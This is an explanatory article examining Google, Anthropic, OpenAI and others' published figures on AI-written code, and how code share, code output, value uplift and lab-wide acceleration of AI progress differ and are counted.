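# AI companies' claims about AI-written code and faster engineering

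## What the claims measure and why they matter

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also write computer code. Since 2025 the companies that build them have also sold coding agents, which take an instruction in plain English and then write, run and correct code on their own, sometimes for hours. The companies use these agents to build their own software, including the next generation of models, and publish figures on the results. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026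 as in 2024. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems and reviews AI companies' risk reports.

People cite all of these claims as evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI development, but some are much more relevant to that question than others. Google's figure is a share of code, Anthropic's is an amount of code per person, and METR's is the rate at which models improve. Inferring a rate of improvement from a share of code takes several uncertain steps.

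### How code reaches a codebase, and what else researchers do

A count of AI-written code depends on the stage at which the company counts it. A software company keeps its code in a shared codebase. An engineer who wants to change something works on a separate copy, writes the new code, runs it and fixes what breaks. The engineer then proposes the change to colleagues, often in what programmers call a "pull request". Automatic tests run on it, and usually at least one other engineer reads it, asks for corrections and approves it. The change then merges, meaning that it becomes part of the shared codebase. Plenty of code never gets that far, such as a script that draws one graph or an experiment that an engineer deletes the next day.

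AI now takes part at every stage. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* that Pichai described Google's 75 percent as code that AI generates and engineers approve. At Anthropic, engineers mostly direct and review while Claude writes the code, and an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs before it can merge. Humans also review the changes, and this has become a new bottleneck.

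Writing and reviewing code is only part of improving an AI model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. The design stage includes most of the coding, as well as data collection. Running a large experiment means spreading it over many machines, watching for signs of failure, and sometimes intervening on a hunch. Favaro and Clark say that Claude already matches skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to pursue. Nobody knows how much of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses one half, roughly the median of what people find reasonable when he asks them.

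### Six quantities that the claims mix up

The published claims concern at least six different things, ranging from what is easiest to count to what people want to know.

| Quantity | Definition | A claim of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI code share | The percentage of new code that a company attributes to AI | "AI writes 75 percent of our new code" |
| Code output | Lines of code that each engineer merges in a given period | "Our engineers merge eight times as much code" |
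| Coding speedup | How many times faster somebody does a given coding task with AI than without it | "That fix took an hour instead of a day" |
| Value uplift | How much more useful output a person produces with AI, after discounting extra work of little worth | "I get twice as much done that matters" |
| Serial labor acceleration | The factor by which staff without AI would have to work faster, in all their activities, to match what they achieve with AI | "AI helps us as much as if we all worked 1.5 times faster" |
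| Overall pace of AI progress | How fast a lab's models improve | "Our models improve twice as fast as before" |

A team can have a high share of AI-written code at almost any level of output. Suppose a team that used to write 100 lines a day by hand now writes 25 and leaves 75 to an agent. AI's share is 75 percent, but the team's output is unchanged. If another team still writes its 100 lines and its agents add 300 more, AI's share is also 75 percent, but output has quadrupled. When a company publishes only the share, readers can't tell which of these teams it resembles.

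Code output is coding speed multiplied by time spent coding. An engineer who codes four times faster and spends twice as many hours coding will merge eight times as much code. But if coding becomes very quick, engineers may shift hours to other work, and output then grows by less than speed does. Lines of code are also an unreliable measure, because AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing.

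### Amdahl's law

When AI speeds up only the coding, the time spent on other work limits how much faster the whole job gets. This is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a piece of research takes ten hours, five of them coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes half an hour and the whole job takes 5.5 hours, which is 1.8 times faster. If AI makes the coding a hundred times faster, the total falls to 5.05 hours, a speedup of 1.98 times. Even if the coding took no time, the other five hours would remain, so faster coding alone can at most double the speed of the research.

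If coding takes up a fraction *p* of the job and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However fast coding becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), which is 1.33 if coding is a quarter of the job and 10 if it is nine tenths. This is one reason why people who disagree about how researchers spend their time also disagree about how useful coding agents are.

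Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher goes on doing the same mix of work. In practice, someone for whom code has become cheap can use more of it. Instead of thinking for a day about which of five experiments to run, a researcher might have an agent write all five. Economists describe how easily one kind of work can stand in for another with a number, the elasticity of substitution (σ). At σ = 0 there is no replacing thought with code at all. The higher the number, the easier the replacement. Kwa uses a standard formula in which a researcher who spent a fraction β of the time on coding, and now codes *g* times faster, gains in total output by a factor of

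[β · *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

If coding takes half the time and becomes ten times faster, output rises by a factor of 1.8 at σ = 0, about 2.3 at σ = 0.5, and about 3.2 as σ approaches 1. The σ = 0 figure is the same as Amdahl's result. Free and instant code would double output at σ = 0 and quadruple it at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 1 or above the formula sets no limit. Kwa says that the right value of σ for AI research is unknown. So even if the extra code is worth writing, the same tenfold coding speedup might raise output by 80 percent or by more than 200 percent.

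### Faster at tasks of less value

That last question matters because people with AI choose different tasks. A METR (2026) note on task substitution gives an example. An engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then doubles the speed of pull requests but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests instead of four of each.

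There are two natural ways to measure how much faster this engineer has become. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how well four extra pull requests make up for documents the engineer might have written instead. A bigger speedup widens the range. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67 percent on the old tasks and 200 percent on the new ones, and the gain in value is 124 percent under METR's simple formula. The gain in value falls between the other two only if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task, and METR acknowledges that they often do not.

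METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. An interactive data dashboard might have taken a week by hand and takes an agent twenty minutes, but it may hardly matter to the project. Someone who builds many dashboards will truthfully report a huge speedup. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, treats its own estimates of time saved by coding agents as an upper bound because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI, while the medians for the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. These are self-reports from a convenience sample, so the figures themselves are not very reliable. The gap between speed and value is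 more informative because the same people gave both answers.

### From one person's work to a lab's progress

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out the distinctions most carefully in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He was responding to a fourfold productivity figure that Anthropic had published without making clear what it meant. Greenblatt lists four things that it might have meant:

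- **Serial labor acceleration.** Imagine speeding up everyone at the company by some factor, in meetings and thinking and writing as well as in coding, but taking away their AI. At what factor would the company be indifferent between that and what it has now?
- **Parallel labor acceleration.** Imagine instead multiplying the number of staff, with newcomers who have the same spread of skills and the same knowledge of the company, again without AI. How many times larger would the company have to be?
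- **Current work acceleration.** If the company had to redo last week's work without AI, how much longer would it take? This is METR's gain on new tasks, applied to a whole company, so Cadillac tasks inflate it.
- **Fraction of work done by AI.** AI code share is an example. Greenblatt finds it hard to convert into any of the others, and says that AI doing 90 percent of the work may be far less useful than staff who work ten times faster.

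A serial factor of 4 is worth much more than a parallel factor of 4, because some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, several times over. AI research is similar, because the result of one experiment determines which to try next. Survey respondents do not seem to distinguish the two factors. METR asked respondents how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the second question but did not clearly get them.

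Even a well-measured value uplift for one person does not carry over to the whole staff. Colleagues have to review an engineer's extra pull requests. Some staff write little code, and others write code for customer products, which may be very valuable to the company without contributing to its next model.

Serial labor acceleration speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because faster researchers still have to wait for compute (the computing power that a lab uses for experiments and training). Greenblatt roughly estimates that research progress grows with labor acceleration to the power 0.55 and with experiment compute to the power 0.45. On that formula, staff who work 4 times faster with unchanged compute make research go about 2.15 times faster. He then assumes that research accounts for two thirds of the improvement in models and that bigger training runs, which AI's help doesn't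 speed up, account for the rest. The overall pace rises to about 1.75 times its original rate, and doubling it would take a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3. He says the exponents are uncertain and finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible too. With those values, the fourfold acceleration would make overall progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

Models can also improve faster without any help from AI if a lab buys more compute. So an estimate that models are improving twice as fast is not evidence of how much AI contributes without a further argument about the cause.

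### Why the answer matters, and who is giving it

Forecasters follow these numbers because AI might speed up its own development. If AI makes researchers faster, better models arrive sooner, and those models may make researchers faster again. Forethought, a research group, concludes that once AI can do all of the research itself, dramatically more advanced systems might follow within months, even without more compute. Its researchers take two obstacles seriously: limited compute caps the number of experiments, and training a new model can take months. They think both have plausible workarounds, since better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past. Favaro and Clark write that a model able to design and build its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable. A reliable figure for serial labor acceleration would be much more useful for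 judging how far this loop has progressed than a reliable figure for AI code share, which is the one most companies publish.

The companies also sell the tools whose effects they report. Chan and colleagues cite Codex from OpenAI, Antigravity from Google and Claude Code from Anthropic as products aimed at automating software engineering, and Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot. A high figure for a company's own use therefore also advertises its product. Pichai gave his 75 percent figure at Google's cloud conference, Cloud Next, and Anthropic was preparing for what *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes as possibly the biggest stock market debut ever. This does not make the numbers false, and Favaro and Clark themselves call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In safety documents,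 companies may even have the opposite incentive. Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI research is a doubling of the overall pace of progress, which gives the company a reason to prefer a low estimate there.

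## Google's share of new code generated by AI

Google's published share of new code generated by AI roughly tripled between October 2024, when Pichai (2024) told investors it was more than a quarter, and April 2026, when it was 75 percent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave updates in its *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). Between those calls, Pichai repeated the figure more loosely in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, quoted on the note-sharing site Amplenote.

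| Date | Speaker and occasion | Share | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai, investor call | More than 25 percent | "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" |
| April 2025 | Pichai, investor call | Well over 30 percent | checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" |
| June 2025 | Pichai, podcast | Around 30 percent | code that "uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is" |
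| October 2025 | Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer, investor call | Nearly half | "all code generated by AI" |
| April 2026 | Pichai, Cloud Next | 75 percent | "AI-generated and approved by engineers" |

Pichai said "nearly" 75 percent on stage at Cloud Next, as the trade publication Capacity (2026) reported, but the written version dropped the "nearly". There seems to be no newer figure. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still used April's number on October 21. A day later, Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026), an article on a Brazilian site about Google, reported that Pichai thinks the percentage has lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

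Pichai gave no totals, so the rise from 25 to 75 percent could mean that Google produced three times as much new code while engineers wrote the same amount by hand, or that it produced the same amount of new code while engineers wrote a third as much by hand.

### What changed in the wording

In April 2025 Pichai redescribed the previous October's 25 percent as the share of checked-in code that "involves" people accepting AI suggestions. Checked-in code is merged code, so he was clearer about the stage at which Google counts, but "involves" is vaguer than "generated". If an engineer merges a 200-line change in which AI completed ten lines, AI generated 5 percent of that code, yet all 200 lines belong to a change that involved an accepted suggestion. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) took Pichai to be talking about people and reported that more than 30 percent of employees accepted AI-suggested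 code. The transcript doesn't support that reading, but his wording is loose enough to explain the mistake.

When Ashkenazi gave the figure in October 2025, she left out the word "new" and any mention of review. She presented it as an example of how AI raises productivity.

In April 2026, Pichai again mentioned engineers, describing the code as "approved by engineers". He also said that Google was shifting to "truly agentic workflows", in which engineers send off groups of agents and supervise them. Approval may therefore involve something different from what it did in 2024, when an engineer typically pressed a key to accept a line or so of suggested code in the editor. An engineer who supervises agents may first see the code as a finished change, hundreds of lines long. The phrase "approved by engineers" covers both cases, however closely anyone read the code.

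### How Google's engineers count

Four months before Pichai's first figure, two Google engineers published one that was twice as high. AI was helping to complete 50 percent of code characters, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, wrote that June. They were measuring code completion, a feature that suggests how to continue the code while the engineer is typing. Their formula was:

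AI code share = accepted AI characters / (typed characters + accepted AI characters)

They left copied and pasted characters out of the denominator.

The share measured this way was rising, so it is very unlikely to have halved by October. Pichai was almost certainly using a different rule. A later paper by some of the same engineers, *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026), suggests what that rule might have been. It kept the numerator but added pasted text to the denominator, except for pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files. For one group of engineers using the same tool over four weeks in March 2025, AI's share was 28.7 percent by this definition and 70.6 percent with pasted text left out of the denominator.

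Together the two figures imply that, of every 100 characters entered in the editor, engineers accepted about 29 from AI, typed 12 and pasted 59. Because most of the code was pasted, the formula's result depends more on whether it counts pasted code than on anything else.

The 28.7 percent is close to what Pichai told investors a month later, so he may well have been counting pasted code too, but it is still below "well over 30 percent". One explanation is that the engineers' figure covers only code completion, and Google's other AI coding tools would have added to the total by then. Google does not appear to have said that Pichai and its engineers use the same method. Neither of the engineers' publications mentions Pichai's figures, and none of his announcements includes a formula.

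If a company switched from counting pasted code to ignoring it, its reported share of AI-generated code could rise from 29 to 71 percent without anyone working differently. There is no sign that Google did this, but the effect is about as large as the entire rise Pichai reported between April 2025 and April 2026. Readers therefore need to know that the counting rule stayed the same before treating that rise as a change in how engineers work.

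The engineers' formula also works poorly for agents. It counts the characters a person accepts from a suggestion, and the average accepted suggestion in March 2025 was 62 characters long. An agent writes or edits whole files, and the engineer sees the result afterwards. Google must have extended or replaced the formula to reach 75 percent with "agentic" code included, but its April 2026 announcements do not explain how.

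The share could rise for reasons that had little to do with more capable AI, even while the formula stayed the same. Suggestions used to arrive too late for fast typists, so Google began reusing earlier suggestions that still fitted what the engineer had typed. Engineers then saw more suggestions and accepted a larger proportion of them, and the AI share grew by 41 percent relative to its previous level. In a separate two-week experiment with more than 2,500 randomly chosen engineers in each group, giving the model better context from the engineer's recent edits and open files raised the share by another 11 percent. Tabachnyk and colleagues call the share a "proxy" for productivity and say that real changes in productivity are harder to measure.

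### An example of how the rules move the share

Suppose that in one week a small team types 3,000 characters of code by hand and accepts 3,000 from AI autocompletion. The engineers also paste 4,000 characters from other parts of the codebase. Meanwhile the company replaces an old software library with a new one, which means changing 10,000 characters in the team's files. Programmers call this kind of change a migration. The AI code share for that week depends on what the company counts:

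| What the company counts | AI characters | All characters | AI code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed and autocompleted code | 3,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| The same, plus pasted code | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30% |
| The same, plus the migration, if an ordinary script did it | 3,000 | 20,000 | 15% |
| The same, plus the migration, if an AI agent did it | 13,000 | 20,000 | 65% |
| Typed, autocompleted and pasted code, minus 1,500 autocompleted characters that engineers deleted before merging | 1,500 | 8,500 | 18% |

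Without autocompletion, the engineers might have typed the same 6,000 characters themselves, and AI's share would have been zero for identical code. Autocompletion saves typing and sometimes the need to look something up in the documentation. But the engineer has usually decided what the code should do by the time a suggestion appears, so autocompletion that supplies half the characters does much less than half the work.

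Google's 2025 formula counts pasted characters only in the denominator, so pasting lowers the share even when the pasted code came from AI. For example, the share falls when an engineer copies a function from a chatbot into the editor. Moving an old function from one file to another has the same effect.

Migration makes the largest difference to the share, which rises or falls depending on whether AI or another tool did the work. Large companies do a lot of this work, and Tabachnyk and colleagues write that maintenance and small incremental changes are at least as common there as building something new. Ordinary scripts have long done some of it, so if agents take over from those scripts, the AI share rises without engineers writing any less code by hand.

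An editor can record a suggestion when the engineer accepts it. If the engineer deletes it ten minutes later, a count based on the editor still includes it, but a count of merged code does not. Neither count includes the removal of old code, so the share leaves out useful work such as spending a week safely deleting 20,000 unused characters.

### What Google has said about speed

Before Google published a company-wide share of AI-generated code, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* described it as an open question how code completion tools affect productivity, beyond engineers' impressions and the suggestions they accept.

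Pichai drew a similar distinction in his interview with Fridman. After mentioning the 30 percent, he said "the most important metric" was how much AI had increased the company's engineering velocity, the speed at which its engineers get work done. He put the increase at 10 percent. The implied comparison is with how fast Google's engineers would work without AI, but Pichai did not explain how the company estimates that.

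A 10 percent increase in velocity means the same work takes about 9 percent less time. If AI's 30 percent of the code had saved 30 percent of all engineering time, velocity would have risen by 43 percent. This gap is expected under Amdahl's law, because coding is only part of engineers' work. If engineers spent a third of their time coding, a 10 percent overall gain would mean coding had become about 1.4 times faster. The estimate predates most of Google's move to agents, so the gain may be much larger now.

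The engineers' publication gives a more detailed estimate for one tool, Transform Code. An engineer selects some code, types a short instruction such as "add tests", and reviews the edit that the AI proposes. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared how output changed over time for about 36,000 developers who started using the tool during 2024 and 18,000 who had not done so by December. They adjusted for role, region, seniority and the kind of code people worked on. Developers who adopted the tool submitted 17.5 percent more changes per month than expected from the comparison (95 percent confidence interval 15.9 to 19.0 percent).

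Engineers chose when to start using the tools, which can bias the estimate. An engineer who moves from planning a project to building it will probably start using coding tools and submit more changes at the same time, and the adjustments can't fully remove this bias. Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they cannot guarantee the exact size of the effect. They find it reassuring that the two groups followed similar trends beforehand and that the gain lasted for months, although it was largest in the first two.

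The 17.5 percent is harder to interpret because, in the same study, the time developers spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size, did not measurably fall. If changes take as long to code as before and developers submit more of them, they are probably spending more hours coding. The tool may have freed those hours, since sessions spent looking things up outside the editor became 3.6 percent shorter, or its users may have been in a coding-heavy phase of their work. A randomized trial, which Google has also run on its own engineers, avoids this problem by assigning the tool at random.

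### The migration that went six times faster

At Cloud Next, Pichai said that engineers working with AI agents had completed a particularly complex migration at Google six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. The agents acted as planners, orchestrators and coders. In the written version of the claim, as Kanchwala reports it, the comparison is with what would have been possible a year earlier "with engineers alone", a qualification Pichai did not make on stage.

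These baselines differ because Google was already trying out AI on migrations in 2025, in exploratory work that Tabachnyk and colleagues mention. What Google could have done in April 2025 therefore includes any help from those early tools, which engineers working alone would not have had. If the tools helped much, the sixfold gain over unaided engineers would be a smaller gain over what Google could do at the time.

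The slower time in Pichai's sixfold comparison is an estimate of how long the migration would have taken, since Google had no reason to do the same job twice. Semafor called such time horizons "pretty impossible to fact-check". Some coverage left out this detail. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* says the migration was finished six times faster than a year earlier, which sounds as if Google had timed two migrations. Pichai also did not say whether he meant calendar time or hours of engineers' work. Many agents working in parallel could cut the calendar time sixfold while saving engineers much less time, if the engineers had to check all the agents' output.

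A migration is also close to the most favorable example Google could have picked, because the goal is precise, the work is repetitive across many files, and existing tests show whether the code still runs. Research offers fewer tasks like this. Pichai said that Google was applying the approach to the rest of its development cycle, including experiments and evaluations, but he gave no speedup for those. His other example was a prototype of the Gemini app for Mac computers, which a team built in a few days using Google's Antigravity agents, but he gave no baseline for comparison.

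### What Google's staff say

Some Google employees dispute the picture these figures give. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* reported that staff were sharing jokes about how bad the company's AI is at writing code, and that they say it makes their jobs harder. 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, said management was pushing AI in software development while many front-line engineers questioned the tools' usefulness based on their own experience.

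Memes are poor evidence of how common a view is, because satisfied engineers have little reason to make them. They are also compatible with the 75 percent figure. An engineer may send an agent's code back several times, rewrite the worst part and then approve the rest. The approved code still counts as AI-generated, and the figure doesn't reflect the time spent correcting it.

DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* is a more systematic source from inside Google, although it predates the 75 percent figure. It comes from a Google research program that studies software teams, and it draws on 1,110 free-text answers that Google engineers gave in the third quarter of 2025 about how AI tools had affected their work. Most of the comments concerned generating code, looking for information, reviewing code and testing. Of these, only writing code, including code for tests, can raise the AI code share. If an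 engineer uses AI to understand an unfamiliar system and then writes a short fix by hand, the share doesn't count that help, so it can understate AI's usefulness as well as overstate it.

The company-wide figure also gives little information about the people whose work matters most for AI progress, because it doesn't separate Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, from products such as Search, Ads, YouTube and Android. Some DeepMind staff may use Anthropic's Claude Code, according to a Business Insider report cited by The Decoder. The Decoder suggests this is because Google had no real alternative, and adds that a dedicated DeepMind team was trying to close the gap. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes friction among employees over who may use which tools.

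In July 2026, Pichai conceded part of the criticism when he acknowledged that Google needs to improve at coding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*). He was responding to doubts about Google's position against its competitors, not to his engineers' complaints.

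## The 90 percent claim at Anthropic and the shares other companies report

Anthropic's best-known figure began as a forecast, while Google's figures describe code that engineers had already approved. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He also said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions, so he wasn't predicting that AI would do 90 percent of a programmer's job.

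Amodei gave a deadline, between June and September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant or which code counts. The Information, a technology news site, took him to mean all code everywhere, and asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, how the forecast had turned out. Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, it estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production, meaning software that people use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but if Amodei meant all code, the forecast fails even if the true share was twice the estimate. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, told the site he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 percent of the code for the parts of a website that users see, but he thought the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

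Amodei maintained that his forecast had been right, at least about his own company. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought the forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. That range is wide, since people would write 30 percent of the code at one end and 10 percent at the other. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly".

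The press mostly dropped the qualification. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran the headline *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, and the article changed "many teams" to "most teams". The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) later described Amodei as having a "target" of 100 percent within months, although he had only said that AI might get there.

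### Greenblatt's check

That October, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, examined the claim. Greenblatt read Amodei's forecast charitably, as one about Anthropic alone. He chose to count code from the sort of work that Anthropic's employees do or might have done, probably measured by what they commit to the company's codebases.

This rule leaves out a lot of code that AI writes at an AI company. Greenblatt excluded code that models write during training, such as their repeated attempts at practice problems, along with artificial training data. Counting it could push the AI share close to 100 percent, and the figure would not show how the staff work. But he included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as a person might plausibly write something like it, such as a web page for viewing the results of an experiment.

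He concluded that AI wrote around 90 percent of the merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and about 50 percent across the company. Both figures can be true. For example, if AI writes 90 percent of the code on four of ten teams and 25 percent on the other six, and the teams merge equal amounts, the company's share is 51 percent.

Greenblatt thought that if he included all useful code, even scripts run once and thrown away, AI's share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. For example, if engineers merge 10,000 lines in a week, half of them written by AI, and also run 30,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 95 percent of them written by AI, then AI wrote 50 percent of the merged code and 84 percent of all the code. Greenblatt thought most people would take Amodei to mean something like merged code, perhaps along with the code for valuable experiments. He also warned that the broader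 share is hard to measure and could change a lot depending on which scripts count.

Greenblatt's 50 percent figure is an outsider's estimate based on Amodei's public remarks and his own private conversations with Anthropic employees. Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's data. At least one employee said publicly, at a conference called The Curve, that AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code. Greenblatt considers that claim false.

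Amodei's range of three to six months suggests that he thought 4.5 months the most likely wait, which Greenblatt translates into about a 65 percent chance of reaching 90 percent within six months. By October, more than seven months after the forecast, Greenblatt expected the total wait to be nine to fifteen months, which would put the date between December 2025 and June 2026. He had not believed the original forecast, and estimates that he would have scored a little over one "bit" better than Amodei, meaning that he would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what actually happened.

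Greenblatt minded the wrong date less than Amodei's failure to admit it. Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing fast, and Greenblatt advised readers not to put much trust in his off-the-cuff numbers. He did trust specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that AI companies publish alongside new models, because those claims go through more checks before publication. He wrote that if Anthropic thought the share mattered, it should publish the number somewhere like a system card and explain how it was measured.

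### Why 90 percent of the code is not a tenfold gain

If AI writes 90 percent of the code and engineers write the other tenth, they don't necessarily get ten times as much done. Amodei said in October that teams were roughly ten times more productive, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI did write 90 percent of the code, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive as without it.

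His main reason was that AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code, which raises AI's share much more than it raises useful output. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. She now writes 30 by hand and Claude writes 270, so AI's share is 90 percent. But only 70 of Claude's lines replace lines she would have written. The other 200 are extra dashboards and scripts, worth a tenth as much per line. The day's code is worth as much as 120 of the old lines, a gain of 20 percent, plus whatever she does with the time she saved on the 70 lines.

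Greenblatt added that the gain would be especially small if staff were using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test the company's own product ("dogfooding"). An engineer doing this may give Claude a task that would have been just as quick to do by hand.

One reader commented that the estimated productivity gain seemed too low. The reader argued that good engineers are responsible for what they merge, so if AI wrote 90 percent of Anthropic's merged code and productivity had not even doubled, the quality of that code must have fallen a long way. The reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

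Review keeps out a lot of bad code, but reviewers mostly check whether code works and fits in with the rest, so a dashboard that few people need can pass easily. Code can therefore have low value per line without being low quality. The two guesses also depend on how engineers spend their time. Under Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain is possible only if coding took up at least three quarters of the job, unless the engineer can use extra code in place of other work. The reader may have assumed a job with much more coding than Greenblatt did, or one where extra code is a better substitute for thinking and planning.

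### Anthropic's own count

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged across the company in May. It said the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when it released a research preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic reported the eightfold rise in code per engineer in the same post.

The rise is too large for the method of measurement to explain most of it, but the starting figure may be too low. Before there were agents, people at Anthropic asked a chatbot for short pieces of code and copied them into a text editor. Unless the company records where code came from, copied code looks the same as code an engineer typed. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it could identify such code in 2024. Some of the increase may therefore come from engineers switching from the chatbot to a tool that records what Claude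 wrote.

A footnote explains why this figure is lower than the one Anthropic's leaders had given in public. Their estimates of 90 percent or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only lines that the company merged into production. Greenblatt had drawn the same distinction eight months earlier. The footnote calls the lower figure conservative because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of the code Claude wrote. The remaining lines, fewer than 20 percent, also include code that ordinary software generated, so people did not write all of them by hand.

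A hypothetical example shows how much the counting method could matter. In a hypothetical 1,000 merged lines, Anthropic's system attributes 800 to Claude. Of the other 200, Claude wrote 20 that the system missed, ordinary tools generated 80, and people wrote 100. Claude's share is 80 percent in the official count. Excluding the automatically generated lines and crediting Claude with the missed ones raises it to 820 out of 920, or 89 percent. So 80 and 90 percent could both be reasonable descriptions of the same merged code, even without counting throwaway scripts. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these adjustments.

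Counting by lines could also inflate Claude's share. If Claude writes one and a half lines where a person would write one, then 80 percent of the lines is about 73 percent of the code measured by what it does. Anthropic does not explain how it counts a line that Claude drafted and an engineer rewrote.

This makes it hard to say when, or whether, Amodei's forecast came true. Read most strictly, it meant 90 percent of merged lines across the whole company, and Anthropic hadn't reported reaching that share fourteen months after the forecast. With the corrections in the footnote, the share may well have been at or near 90 percent by then, which would fit Greenblatt's window of nine to fifteen months. His estimate of 50 percent for October 2025 also looks plausible in hindsight. If the share grew at a constant rate from the low single digits in February 2025 to 80 percent in May 2026, it was about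 45 percent that October, though growth may have been uneven.

### One engineer's code and a whole company's

Some engineers say that AI now writes "100 percent of my code". In June, Anthropic quoted an employee who had started relying heavily on Claude about a year earlier and had not written any code personally for around five months. This is compatible with a company-wide share of a little over 80 percent, but it doesn't show that the true share is higher. Anthropic picked the quotation from internal discussions, and people who have stopped writing code by hand have more reason to mention it than people who still do.

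A company-wide count by lines can also be misleading because engineers who merge more code have more influence on it. Suppose a company has ten engineers. Five leave all the coding to agents and merge 400 lines a day each, and the other five write everything by hand and merge 100 lines each. AI's share is 2,000 of 2,500 lines, or 80 percent, even though half of the engineers don't use AI to write code. The share could also be 80 percent at a company where the median engineer uses AI much more, so the total isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. A company could publish the share for each engineer alongside the total, but none of the companies here seems to have done so.

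### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have said

TechYes' *Sam Altman* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying at the company's 2025 developer conference that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users". Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Altman was describing the share of new code written by people who use Codex, not the share written by AI. If an engineer asks Codex to fix one bug and types everything else by hand, all of that engineer's code counts.

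The latest figure for OpenAI comes from its president, Greg Brockman. According to The Next Web, he said at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital on April 30, 2026, that AI was writing about 80 percent of the company's code. The site also quotes him as saying that it is hard to know what percentage AI is not writing. It notes that the figure could mean that AI wrote 80 percent of the lines in OpenAI's codebase, or only that AI was involved somehow in 80 percent of the coding work, and concludes that the quoted remark fits the second reading better.

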